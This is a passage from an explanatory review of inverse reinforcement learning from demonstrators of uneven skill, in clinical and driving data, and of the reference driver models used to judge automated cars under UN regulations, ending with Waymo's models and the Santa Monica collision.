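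ILEED's largest gains over competing methods came when good demonstrators were rare. In a grid world with obstacles, where nine of the ten simulated demonstrators acted almost at random, it scored 0.91 and ordinary imitation scored 0.18. In another task, a robot arm had to put a square nut on a rod, using demonstrations from six people. Averaged across seven mixtures of demonstrators, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the strongest rival imitation method. The two methods tied at 78% when both used all six people's demonstrations.

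In a test on chess endgames, Beliaev and colleagues sorted players into five groups by their ratings, which ILEED was not given. Its skill estimates put the groups in the right order, from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest. This is good evidence that ILEED can rank demonstrators, but it doesn't show that an estimate of 0.93 corresponds to any particular rate of finding the right move.

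There is much less evidence that ILEED can identify the situations in which each demonstrator is skilled. Only one of its four experiments used a separate skill value for each situation, because in the others a single value per demonstrator worked just as well. It had three simulated demonstrators, each expert at one of three tasks. When they acted almost at random on the other two, ILEED's policy scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When all three were expert at everything, it scored 0.89, slightly below their 0.94. Beliaev and colleagues had not yet compared estimated with true skills in settings where skill varies by situation, the comparison a hospital or carmaker would most want to see.

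### When everyone makes the same mistake

If nine of ten drivers roll through a certain stop sign 95% of the time and the tenth stops there 95% of the time, ILEED best fits the data by treating rolling through as the correct action, rating the nine drivers as highly skilled, and giving the careful driver a skill of zero. This happens because ILEED explains departures from the best policy as random choice, and random choice would not make nine people do the same thing. More recordings of the same drivers would only strengthen this result.

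The same danger exists in medicine. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, looked for poor treatment in a Boston hospital's records of 4,488 patients with hypotension and 6,224 with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from the treatment of all these patients. They then scored each patient's treatment by how much expected reward the clinicians gave up by not choosing the best action under that function. In their main analysis, they discarded the worst-scoring half of the records and inferred the reward function again from the rest.

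This procedure measures how far a doctor's treatment differs from what colleagues usually do. It finds bad treatment only if the usual treatment is good, and a doctor who adopted a better treatment before everyone else would score badly. For both conditions, patients whose records were discarded were not significantly more or less likely to die in hospital. This doesn't prove that the scores are worthless, because death is a crude measure when some patients arrive much sicker than others. But it leaves little independent evidence that the low-scoring treatment was worse. Bovenzi and colleagues found that low-scoring treatment tended to leave patients in states with lower inferred reward, but they had inferred that reward from the same clinicians' behaviour, so the result can't show that the consensus was right.

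### Lack of skill or different goals

ILEED's random mistakes are also unlike most human ones. A driver who fails to brake for an obstacle is much more likely to swerve around it than to accelerate into it, but ILEED's random component gives both the same probability. The assumption of noisy rationality is more realistic, because it makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, r(s,a')}}$$

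Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ is the skill parameter. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and at large $\beta$ it almost always picks the best action. Suppose braking is worth 10 points, swerving 9, carrying on 2 and accelerating 0. A driver with $\beta = 0.5$ brakes 61% of the time, swerves 37% and accelerates less than 1%. A driver with $\beta = 0.1$ brakes 37% of the time, swerves 33% and accelerates 14%. When actions have lasting consequences, the formula uses each action's long-run value instead of its immediate reward.

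Only the product of $\beta$ and $r$ affects the predictions. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ gives the same behaviour, so one person's actions aren't enough to distinguish low skill from low stakes. If several people share a goal, their skill can be compared, because a difference in how consistently they choose the better action must come from $\beta$.

But people may not share a goal, or may misjudge how much each part of it matters. A driver who overvalues saving time will brake late on every trip, which is a systematic error, not a random one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) extended the earlier method to cover such cases. In the extended method, IRLEED, demonstrator $i$ acts on a distorted reward $r + \epsilon_i$, where the bias $\epsilon_i$ represents consistent misjudgement. The skill parameter $\beta_i$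 represents how reliably the demonstrator acts on their own view of the reward. IRLEED infers the shared reward $r$ along with each demonstrator's bias and skill parameter, and it gives demonstrators with a higher $\beta_i$ more influence on $r$.

IRLEED did best where demonstrators were consistent but biased. In grid worlds with 121 combinations of bias and randomness, its policies scored 30.3% higher on average than those from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the demonstrators were both biased and erratic. When the programs could learn only from the records, IRLEED scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator and ILEED 0.84 times. On the video game Space Invaders, adding recordings of human players to demonstrations by a trained program raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910, although the human recordings were almost useless on their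 own. IRLEED did less well on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where learning from a mixture of good and bad demonstrators was still worse than learning from the good one alone.

These tests mostly measure how well the learned policy performs, not whether the program has correctly divided a person's behaviour into goals, bias and skill. More than one division can fit the same behaviour. If a driver acts as though saving a minute were worth 6 points, the true value could be 4 with a bias of 2, or 0 with a bias of 6. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the basic fit allows the program to set the shared reward to zero and give each demonstrator a separate one. In the practical version they penalise large biases, which favours a shared reward close to what most demonstrators seem to want. A bias that everyone shares will therefore still be counted as part of the true goal. They also offer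 no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward function than the ordinary method.

Outside information about skill can narrow the possibilities. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, assume that one demonstrator is optimal and that the analyst knows a limit, $\xi_i$, on how much worse each of the others is. A candidate reward function has to make the first demonstrator's behaviour optimal and keep every other demonstrator's shortfall within the limit:

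$$V^{\pi_1}(s) - V^{\pi_i}(s) \le \xi_i \quad \text{for every situation } s$$

$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward that an agent following policy $\pi$ can expect from situation $s$ onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a racing team knows that its test driver brakes earlier than its champion and loses at most three tenths of a second per lap. From the champion's record alone, the team can infer that braking late is at least as good as braking early. If the two drive identically otherwise, the team can also infer from the test driver's record that braking late saves at most three tenths per lap.

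Poiani and colleagues show that a weaker demonstrator is most informative when they act differently from the best one but perform almost as well. A demonstrator adds nothing if they behave identically to the best one, or if the limit on how much worse they perform is so loose that any reward function satisfies it. Racing teams can work out such limits from lap times. It is hard to see how a hospital could do so, since it would first have to identify an optimal doctor and then measure how far everyone else falls short.

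### Clinicians' goals and habits

Hospitals may want to know what their doctors are trying to achieve even if they don't plan to grade them. An intensive care doctor who gives a vasopressor might say the aim is to raise the patient's blood pressure, without mentioning the equally important aim of keeping the dose low enough to avoid harm. A program based only on this explanation could recommend dangerous doses.

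Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez tried to infer doctors' unspoken aims from the records of 16,502 intensive care patients. Because they could not test treatments on patients, their program estimated a treatment's effect from similar patients who had received it. They had interviewed intensive care doctors and found that the doctors think in ranges, such as acceptable and worrying blood pressure, so they built the reward function from combinations of ranges. This let a clinical expert inspect it. He confirmed that parts of it made sense, including some measurements he might not have thought to list, and judged other parts to be possible artefacts.

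One expert's review is a fairly weak test. The inference also assumes that the clinicians' decisions were nearly optimal, so it is a poor basis for judging their skill. If doctors routinely gave vasopressors too late, the program would infer that they found a period of low blood pressure acceptable.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) presents a method in which the analyst states the goal in advance and then describes how a person's decisions depart from it. Its main example uses three such descriptions. An optimistic clinician plans as though outcomes will be better than the evidence suggests. A rigid one keeps to a habitual policy even when another action would achieve more, and an adaptive one readily changes their beliefs when new results arrive.

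Describing why someone's decisions fall short can be more useful than a single skill score. Two doctors may both order too few follow-up scans, one because she expects her patients to stay well and the other because he always orders one a year. Showing the first doctor how often such patients deteriorate might help her, while the second probably needs a reminder system. However, the accuracy of these descriptions depends on the goal the analyst chose. If the doctors were also trying to spare frail patients the journey to the scanner, and the analyst left that out, their sensible restraint would look like optimism or rigidity.

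### Missing observations

Databases omit much of what doctors notice at the bedside. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) gives an example in which treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is best for everyone else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, and the doctors always choose correctly, but the database does not include blood pressure. An analyst using ordinary methods may then conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time.

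The problem is worse when comparing doctors. Suppose ILEED estimated that B was the best treatment for everyone. A doctor who treated every patient correctly, and half of whose patients had low blood pressure, would choose A and B equally often. With two treatments, this is how ILEED models someone with no skill.

Benac and colleagues ask how small a gap in the record would be enough to make the observed treatment optimal. For each patient $n$, they introduce a set of adjustments, $z_n$, to the rewards of the available treatments. The adjustments stand in for whatever the doctor knew and the database lacks. The aim is to find

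$$\min_{z,\,\theta} \sum_n \lVert z_n \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{n,t} d\big(a_{nt},\, \pi^*_{\theta}(z_n, x_{nt})\big) \le \zeta$$

where $x_{nt}$ is what the database contains about patient $n$ at time $t$, $a_{nt}$ is the treatment given, $\theta$ defines a reward function common to all patients, $d$ measures the mismatch between the actual treatment and the optimal one, and $\zeta$ is the mismatch that the analyst will tolerate.

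The program first infers the shared reward function from the recorded data alone. It then freezes that function and looks for the smallest adjustments that account for the remaining decisions. Otherwise, the program could improve its fit by changing the goal for everyone. Each adjustment counts once per patient, however many decisions it affects, because a single unrecorded fact can influence a whole course of treatment.

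The method gave sensible results in simulations where the right answer was known. In a navigation task, one hidden fact determined whether the demonstrator turned left or right. Standard inverse reinforcement learning correctly predicted 67.9% of the actions around that turn, and the adjustments raised this to 99.6%. The average size of the adjustments was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined one turn, 1.1 when one fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts determined two turns. In a cancer treatment simulator, the size rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

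They also applied the method to real intensive care records of hypotension treatment.

| Data available to the program | Actions matched without adjustments | Actions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

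Adding useful measurements cut the size of the adjustments by more than half, while adding nearly useless ones barely changed it. This suggests that the size tracks missing information that matters for treatment. The match rate is much less informative, because the adjustments are flexible enough to reproduce most actions from very little information. With them, the program matched about 90% of actions even when its only input was the time.

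The method cannot tell whether the clinicians were skilled, because it assumes that they acted nearly optimally and calculates what else would have to be true. The 5.63 that remains when all the measurements are included may come from things that doctors saw at the bedside, from uneven treatment, or from both. The figure has no natural unit, since it depends on settings that the researchers kept fixed between comparisons. Still, a large figure is a good reason not to grade doctors from the database. A hospital could ask doctors to write down what they noticed, add their notes to the data, and check whether the figure falls.

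### An inferred driver model on the motorway

One advantage of driving data over hospital records is that researchers can simulate the recorded situation with an inferred driver model in it and watch what happens. *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2022) did this with a model copied from an experimental controller for automated cars. Such controllers predict how nearby drivers will react before choosing what to do, so a bad driver model could make the car pull out at the wrong moment.

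The model assumes that drivers want to keep to their preferred speed, stay in the middle of a lane, stay on the road, and keep away from other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates how much weight each driver gives to each of these goals. Siebinga and colleagues took 5,581 changes into the left lane from drone recordings of German motorways and tried to fit the weights separately to each one. The fitting procedure failed on 2,302 of them, apparently because it was moving towards weights that would reward drivers for departing from their preferred speed.

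That left 3,279 simulated drivers. Each started in the same position as the human it had learned from and had perfect information about what the surrounding cars would do.

| What the simulated driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the human had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car in front | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

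In all, 41.7% crashed or left the road; none of the humans had done either. The preprint by Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) has the same counts. Including the failed fits, the model reproduced fewer than a quarter of the original lane changes.

Even the simulated drivers that changed lane left a smaller safety margin than the humans. One measure of risk, closing speed divided by the distance to the car in front, averaged 0.47 per second for the model and 0.19 for the humans at the moment of crossing into the next lane. At constant speed, these values correspond to roughly two and five seconds before a collision, respectively.

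Many of the crashes occurred because the program treated competent overtaking as a sign that the driver cared little about collisions. The model puts a fixed danger zone around every car, and human drivers often entered one when they moved into a busy left lane to overtake. The program could fit this behaviour only by assigning a low weight to collisions. With that weight, the simulated driver had no reason to enter the danger zone in the left lane, so it stayed in its own lane and hit the car ahead.

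The model also planned only a fifth of a second ahead, or about six metres at the average speed in the recordings, so it could not represent a driver who accepts a crowded lane now to pass a lorry later. Siebinga and colleagues suggest that part of the mismatch may come from fitting each simulated driver to a single lane change, but they expect more data to help only slightly because the main fault is in the list of things drivers are assumed to care about. They tested only one model, and inverse reinforcement learning with better features might do much better. They recommend replacing distance with measures that human drivers are known to respond to, such as the time left before a collision.

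They also recommend checking which manoeuvre a model performs before measuring how closely its path follows the human's. A simulated car that clips a vehicle in the next lane may be less than a metre from the human's path, so an average error in metres could make a crash look like a good prediction.

The same researchers later modelled merging traffic differently in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (2024). Their newer model starts from the risk each driver perceives, includes communication between the two drivers, and does not assume that either driver is rational.

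## Models of a competent human driver

A faulty driver model can do more harm in a regulation than in a single car's controller, like the one Siebinga and colleagues examined, because regulators would use the faulty model to help decide which automated cars a company may sell.

### The legal standard

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, approved UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which both apply to automated driving systems at Level 3 and above. Their central principle, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), is that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver".

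The two sets of rules take the same approach but belong to different treaties, because countries certify cars in different ways. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's member countries object within six months, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027. In the United States, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft Global Technical Regulation, including how it might relate to future American rules.

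Both sets of rules require a safety case rather than a standard driving test for machines. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that this is a structured argument, written by the manufacturer, with evidence that the system is safe enough. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and trials on real roads. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must also show that their simulators are credible, run an audited safety management system, and keep monitoring their cars after release. In the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on these measures than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

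This leaves open what a competent and careful driver would do in a given situation, and manufacturers are the first to decide. A proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept, allowing for national differences. It treats no single approach as better and lets manufacturers combine several. One option is a reference driver model, a simulated human driver against which the automated system is compared. Another is a behaviour-based approach, which presumably starts from a description of what careful drivers do, such as slowing down near children.

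The proposal also calls for care in choosing and interpreting data on human drivers. A country's average crash rate, for example, includes crashes by drunk and sleepy drivers, so a system that only matched it could be much less safe than a competent and careful driver.

There is a good case for this flexibility, because a single official model would be hard to apply to both a lorry on a motorway and a taxi in a city centre, and hard to replace once a better one came along. But a manufacturer that chooses its own benchmark has an incentive to choose one that is easy to beat, so the approval authority has to be able to recognise a weak benchmark. Experience with an earlier UN regulation shows that this is difficult.

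### The two drivers in Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on the motorway at Level 3. It is much more specific than the new rules, because one of its annexes describes two reference driver models with equations and numbers. The models are meant to separate preventable conflicts from unpreventable ones. A conflict is a traffic situation that ends in a crash unless someone takes evasive action.

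The annex covers three kinds of conflict: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, a competent and careful human could presumably have prevented it, and the automated system should prevent it too. If the simulated driver crashes, the crash may count as unpreventable. The regulation says only that "guidance can be taken" from the models, so their results alone do not decide whether a crash was preventable.

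The first model reacts when certain measurements cross fixed limits, so it is convenient to call it the threshold model. In a cut-in, it works as follows:

1. It ignores a car in the next lane until that car strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. Smaller movements count as normal wandering.
2. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to get to the brake.
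3. It brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is under 2 seconds.
4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², which is a hard emergency stop, and stays there.

Suppose that a slower car cuts in, that the closing speed is 10 m/s, and that the gap is 20 m when the slower car leaves its wandering zone. During the delay of 1.15 seconds, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m, so 8.5 m is left when the model starts to brake. If the other car keeps a constant speed, the distance needed to bring the closing speed down to zero is

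$$\left(10 \times 0.6 - \frac{7.6 \times 0.6^2}{6}\right) + \frac{7.72^2}{2 \times 7.6} \approx 5.5 + 3.9 \approx 9.5 \text{ m}$$

The term in brackets is the distance covered while the braking builds up, and 7.72 m/s is the closing speed at the end of that time. The modelled driver has about a metre too little room and hits the other car at a closing speed of nearly 4 m/s. A driver who braked half a second earlier would have had 13.5 m of room and avoided the crash with 4 m to spare.

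The threshold model's delay is the same however fast the other car moves sideways. Suppose both cars are 1.8 m wide and the lanes are 3.5 m wide. After leaving its wandering zone, the other car has to move about another 1.3 m sideways before it is in the way. At 0.5 m/s this takes 2.7 seconds, which gives the model plenty of time. At 1.5 m/s it takes 0.9 seconds, and the other car is in the way before the model starts to brake. In the second case, a human would probably notice that the car was swerving and react faster.

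The second model in the annex, the Fuzzy Safety Model, is designed to behave more like a driver who anticipates danger. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this is dangerous" can be true to a degree, from 0 to 1. The model first predicts the paths of both cars and checks whether they might collide. If so, it calculates two scores. The proactive score rises when the car is no longer being driven defensively, for instance because it is too close to the car ahead. The critical score rises above zero when a crash is imminent.

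While the critical score is zero, braking is proportional to the proactive score, up to a comfortable 4 m/s². A proactive score of 0.5 therefore produces braking of 2 m/s². Once the critical score rises above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s². Even this maximum is gentler than the threshold model's emergency stop, so the fuzzy model depends on braking early. In the cut-in above, it would need about 10.6 m even at full braking.

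Neither model can steer, so both would class a crash as unpreventable when there is no room to brake, even if a human driver might have avoided it by swerving into an empty lane.

### How the models compare with real drivers

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tests both models on cut-ins that real drivers had survived. The recordings came from a project in which, over two years, more than 3,000 American volunteers drove on public roads with cameras and radar in their cars. A search of its database found 685 events in which another car had moved in front of a volunteer. An earlier student project had reviewed 209 of these and kept 51. Of those 51, Olleja and colleagues could reconstruct 38 well enough to use.

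The researchers worked out the other car's path from the video, almost frame by frame. They then removed the human driver's braking from the record and let the driver's car continue at a constant speed until the model braked, while the other car followed its original path. All 38 drivers had avoided a crash, so a model of a competent and careful driver should have avoided one every time.

| | Human drivers | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
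|---|---|---|---|
| Events in which the driver or model braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braking began while the other car was still wholly in its lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The threshold model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked. All three of its crashes involved a car that moved sideways relatively fast, as one would expect from a model with a fixed delay. The four events in which it never braked ended without a crash.

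When Olleja and colleagues ran the simulations with no braking at all, only 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. The threshold model crashed in three of these 24 events, or 13%. With so few events, the true failure rate in conflicts that need a reaction could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 32%. The evidence that the model brakes late is much stronger than the evidence about how often it crashes.

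The fuzzy model avoided every crash, partly because it braked for things that most people would ignore. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human did, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues cite an earlier study by Mattas and colleagues, in which the fuzzy model often braked in ordinary motorway traffic although the neighbouring cars never left their lanes.

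Braking earlier than these drivers is not a fault in itself, because they were not chosen for being careful. Two thirds of them were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed American drivers, and young drivers tend to be slower to spot hazards. The project also found its near-crashes mainly by searching for hard braking and swerving, so a careful driver who saw the cut-in coming and eased off the accelerator would usually not appear in the database.

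Other parts of the selection favoured safer drivers. The project's search would have missed drivers who never noticed the other car and avoided a crash only by luck. The 38 events exclude any in which distraction contributed, although distraction was a factor in only 6.3% of the original 685. They also exclude crashes, which guarantees the human drivers a perfect score. This probably matters little, because only three of the 685 events were crashes.

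Olleja and colleagues think their drivers were about average or somewhat worse. If so, the result counts even more against the threshold model, because a competent and careful driver should brake earlier than an average one, and this model brakes later. The result is harder to interpret for the fuzzy model. Some of its early braking may be the kind of caution the law requires, and some is a reaction to harmless wandering.

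The study covers only drivers on American roads who braked when another car cut in. It can't show how the models perform when the car ahead brakes, or how they compare with drivers who swerve. It also assumes that each driver braked because of the cut-in, but some may have been reacting to something else.

### Benchmarks that are too weak or too strict

A benchmark that is too weak classes some crashes as unpreventable when a good driver would have avoided them. In the worked example, the threshold model hits the other car, so an automated system that also crashed there would not be penalised, even though a driver who braked half a second earlier would have avoided the collision. Half a second is also the median delay that Olleja and colleagues measured.

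A benchmark that is too strict requires more than the law does. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts slightly towards the automated car, drifts back, and then swerves in front of it two seconds later. The fuzzy model may slow down at the first drift and so avoid the crash. A competent and careful human would ignore the drift and might then be unable to avoid the crash. An automated system could therefore fail the benchmark for a crash that no reasonable driver could have prevented.

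A strict benchmark like this can make roads less safe. A manufacturer could satisfy it by making its cars brake whenever a neighbouring vehicle wobbles. Passengers would find this annoying, and drivers behind would not expect it, which could cause crashes of a different kind. A strict benchmark could also keep a system off the road that would have been safer than the drivers it replaced.

The two models can also give contradictory results. In the three events in which the threshold model crashed, the fuzzy model did not, so the same regulation could be used to classify those crashes as either unpreventable or preventable. An approval authority would have to choose between the models, and the regulation presents both as competent and careful.

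Olleja and colleagues recommend that future models account for urgency, for example by including the other car's sideways speed. They also recommend checking models against near-crashes and crashes as well as everyday traffic, and comparing the timing of braking as well as the number of collisions. A model that avoided every crash by braking constantly would pass a test that only counted collisions.

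### NIEON and ReD

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has developed a reference driver model that includes urgency. The model is called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. It simulates a driver who is sober, awake and looking in the right direction, a standard that some human drivers don't meet.

NIEON is mainly a model of when a driver reacts. It assumes that drivers constantly expect traffic to develop in a certain way and start to react when something violates that expectation. If a car ahead suddenly stops, the surprise builds up quickly and the driver brakes soon. If the car slows down gradually, the driver takes longer to realise that anything is wrong. The response time therefore depends on the situation, whereas in the threshold model it is always 1.15 seconds.

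Waymo researchers compared the company's driving system with NIEON in simulations of 16 reconstructed conflicts. Waymo's system prevented 12 of the crashes and NIEON prevented 10. This is encouraging because NIEON models a driver who is never distracted. But a difference of two conflicts could easily be chance, and Waymo built both the driving system and the benchmark. Crash rates on public roads provide a check that does not depend on any model of a human driver.

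In 2026 Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026) describes the model behind it. Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo and three at Delft University of Technology. One of the Delft authors, Arkady Zgonnikov, also co-wrote the motorway study in which many simulated drivers crashed.

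The new model chooses what to do as well as when to do it. It can brake, swerve, accelerate or combine these, and it can change its mind halfway through. It rests on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes behaviour as an effort to avoid surprise. The simulated driver prefers certain outcomes, such as making progress and not crashing, and counts departures from them as surprising. At each moment, the simulation goes through these steps:

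1. The driver looks at the other car. People can't measure distance and speed directly, so the model gives the driver only the car's apparent size and how fast that size is growing. A car of width $W$ at distance $d$, with a closing speed of $v$, grows at a rate of about $Wv/d^2$. At twice the distance the rate is only a quarter as high, and below a certain rate the driver notices nothing.

2. The driver imagines many possible paths for the other car. At first these are mostly paths that obey the rules of the road, such as staying in lane. Once the other car breaks a rule, the driver stops trusting it and considers a wider range of paths.

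3. The driver checks the current plan against those paths. The worse the plan looks, the more surprise $s_t$ it generates, and the surprise adds up over time:

$$E_t = E_{t-1} + \lambda s_t$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how fast surprise accumulates. While the total $E_t$ is below a threshold, the driver sticks to the plan.

4. When the total reaches the threshold, the driver considers a limited number of new plans and picks the best one. A good plan avoids a collision or at least softens it, keeps a safe distance, stays in lane, maintains speed and avoids harsh braking or steering. The model also gives some credit to plans that would provide useful information.

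5. The driver carries out the first part of the plan, and the process repeats. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other takes 0.2 seconds.

In one simulation, two cars travel at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, and the car ahead suddenly brakes. The simulated driver behind it takes 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 seconds to move the foot. The total response time of 1.4 seconds results from the situation and the driver's limits, so nobody had to specify it in advance.

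Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict. When the car ahead brakes, people generally respond faster if the gap is short, and so did the model. When an oncoming car drifts into the driver's lane, the right response depends on its angle. In a British driving simulator, most people escaped a steep incursion by steering towards the opposite lane and a shallow one by steering towards the shoulder. Most people crashed when the angle was in between. The model reproduced all three patterns, although it often steered later than people when the incursion was shallow.

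They then tested the model, with the same settings, on a conflict they had not used for tuning. In a Canadian simulator study, another car turned right at a red light into the participant's path. The model usually avoided the crash if the other car had first stopped at the line, and often crashed if the other car had not stopped. The 26 people in each version of the test did much the same, and the model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. This is the most persuasive result in the study, because a model with enough adjustable settings can fit almost any behaviour used to tune it.

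However, a model that matches the simulator participants does not necessarily meet the legal standard, because they were not selected for being competent and careful. In the incursion at the middle angle, the model crashed in 82.3% of runs, which is realistic but makes it an undemanding benchmark for that scenario. When Schumann and colleagues let the simulated driver consider ten times as many plans, the figure fell to 51.6%. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, the simulated driver reacted at once and avoided every crash with the car that ran the red light.

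The strictness of the benchmark therefore depends on how many human limitations the modeller includes. Data on ordinary drivers can show which settings are realistic, but not how much better than ordinary a careful driver should be. Waymo's description of ReD as a benchmark for a careful and competent driver involves both a scientific finding and a judgement about what society should expect of drivers.

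Because the model includes chance, its results also vary from run to run. Regulators who want to sort conflicts into preventable and unpreventable would have to decide how to classify one in which the simulated driver crashes in half the runs. They could compare the system's crash probability with the model's, but they would still have to decide how large a difference matters.

ReD needs no human annotators, so Waymo can potentially run it on thousands of scenarios. Waymo has also released the research code for non-commercial use, which lets outside researchers check the model against other data. Such checks would partly address the concern that a manufacturer is setting the standard for judging its own product.

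### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary notice, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. The speed limit was 25 mph there but 15 mph about 40 feet back. The girl reported minor injuries.

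Waymo said that its car braked to under 6 mph before it hit the child. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the company added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The statement did not name the model, but NIEON was Waymo's established model at the time.

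An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, a difference that matters a great deal to a child. If the car and the human both braked at 7.6 m/s² from 17 mph, the car would only have had to start braking about 0.3 seconds earlier to produce this difference. A machine could plausibly react that much sooner, so the claim may well be correct.

But it addresses only who would have reacted better from 17 mph. Five days after the collision, the US regulator, NHTSA, opened a broader investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the drop-off time and the presence of children. A careful driver might have noticed the queue of cars and the crossing guard and slowed down before any child appeared.

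NIEON can't show whether an automated car approached a conflict too fast, because it gives the simulated human driver the same approach speed. It predicts when a driver would respond to a conflict, so the simulation has to begin with a car that already has a position and a speed.

Some rough figures show how much this can matter. Suppose that a human needs one second to react and then brakes at 7.6 m/s². To hit the girl at 14 mph from an approach speed of 17 mph, this driver must first have seen her about 8.8 m away. The same driver, seeing her at the same distance, would have done very differently at other speeds:

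| Approach speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 8 mph |
| 12 mph | No impact |

These figures illustrate the crash rather than reconstruct it, since they assume that the brakes work instantly and that the girl would have been in the same place. Still, a human with ordinary reflexes who had kept to the 15 mph limit from the previous stretch of road would have done almost as well as Waymo's car, and one who had slowed to 12 mph would have stopped in time.

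The table can also be read in Waymo's favour, because its car was driving 8 mph below the limit and many human drivers might have gone faster. Compared with a driver at 25 mph, the car's approach would look cautious and its advantage would be even larger. Settling the question would require measuring how fast people drive on that street when children are arriving, and then deciding whether the usual speed is a careful one.

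Waymo says that ReD can model proactive avoidance, meaning how a competent driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts. In principle, such a model could choose its own approach speed. The three published tests do not yet show that it would choose well near a school, because all of them involve another car that the driver can see and none involves a pedestrian. The girl in Santa Monica stepped in from the side and had been hidden behind an object. Schumann and colleagues write that the model still needs a way to represent how people perceive someone stepping in from the side, and better ways to reason about road users hidden behind objects.

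Some careless driving never produces a conflict. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a separate investigation into Waymo cars that had passed school buses with flashing red lights, mostly after the company had installed a software fix. If no child is crossing, a model of emergency braking does not apply. A behaviour-based benchmark would catch the fault immediately, because it would check whether the car stops for the bus.

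NHTSA has asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and detect children and groups of children. The answers are left blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. In November the agency was still investigating the collision, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating separately, and its preliminary notice in March did not give a probable cause.

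## Testing the competence of the machine

A regulator can use a reference driver model to set the pass mark for a single conflict, but not to work out how often an automated car will crash in all the driving it does. Measuring that rate by letting the car drive and counting its crashes takes a very long time because crashes are so rare.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose a car crashes at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without a crash is $e^{-\lambda n}$. If the car has in fact had no crashes, the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible is the one that would produce such a clean record 5% of the time:

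$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

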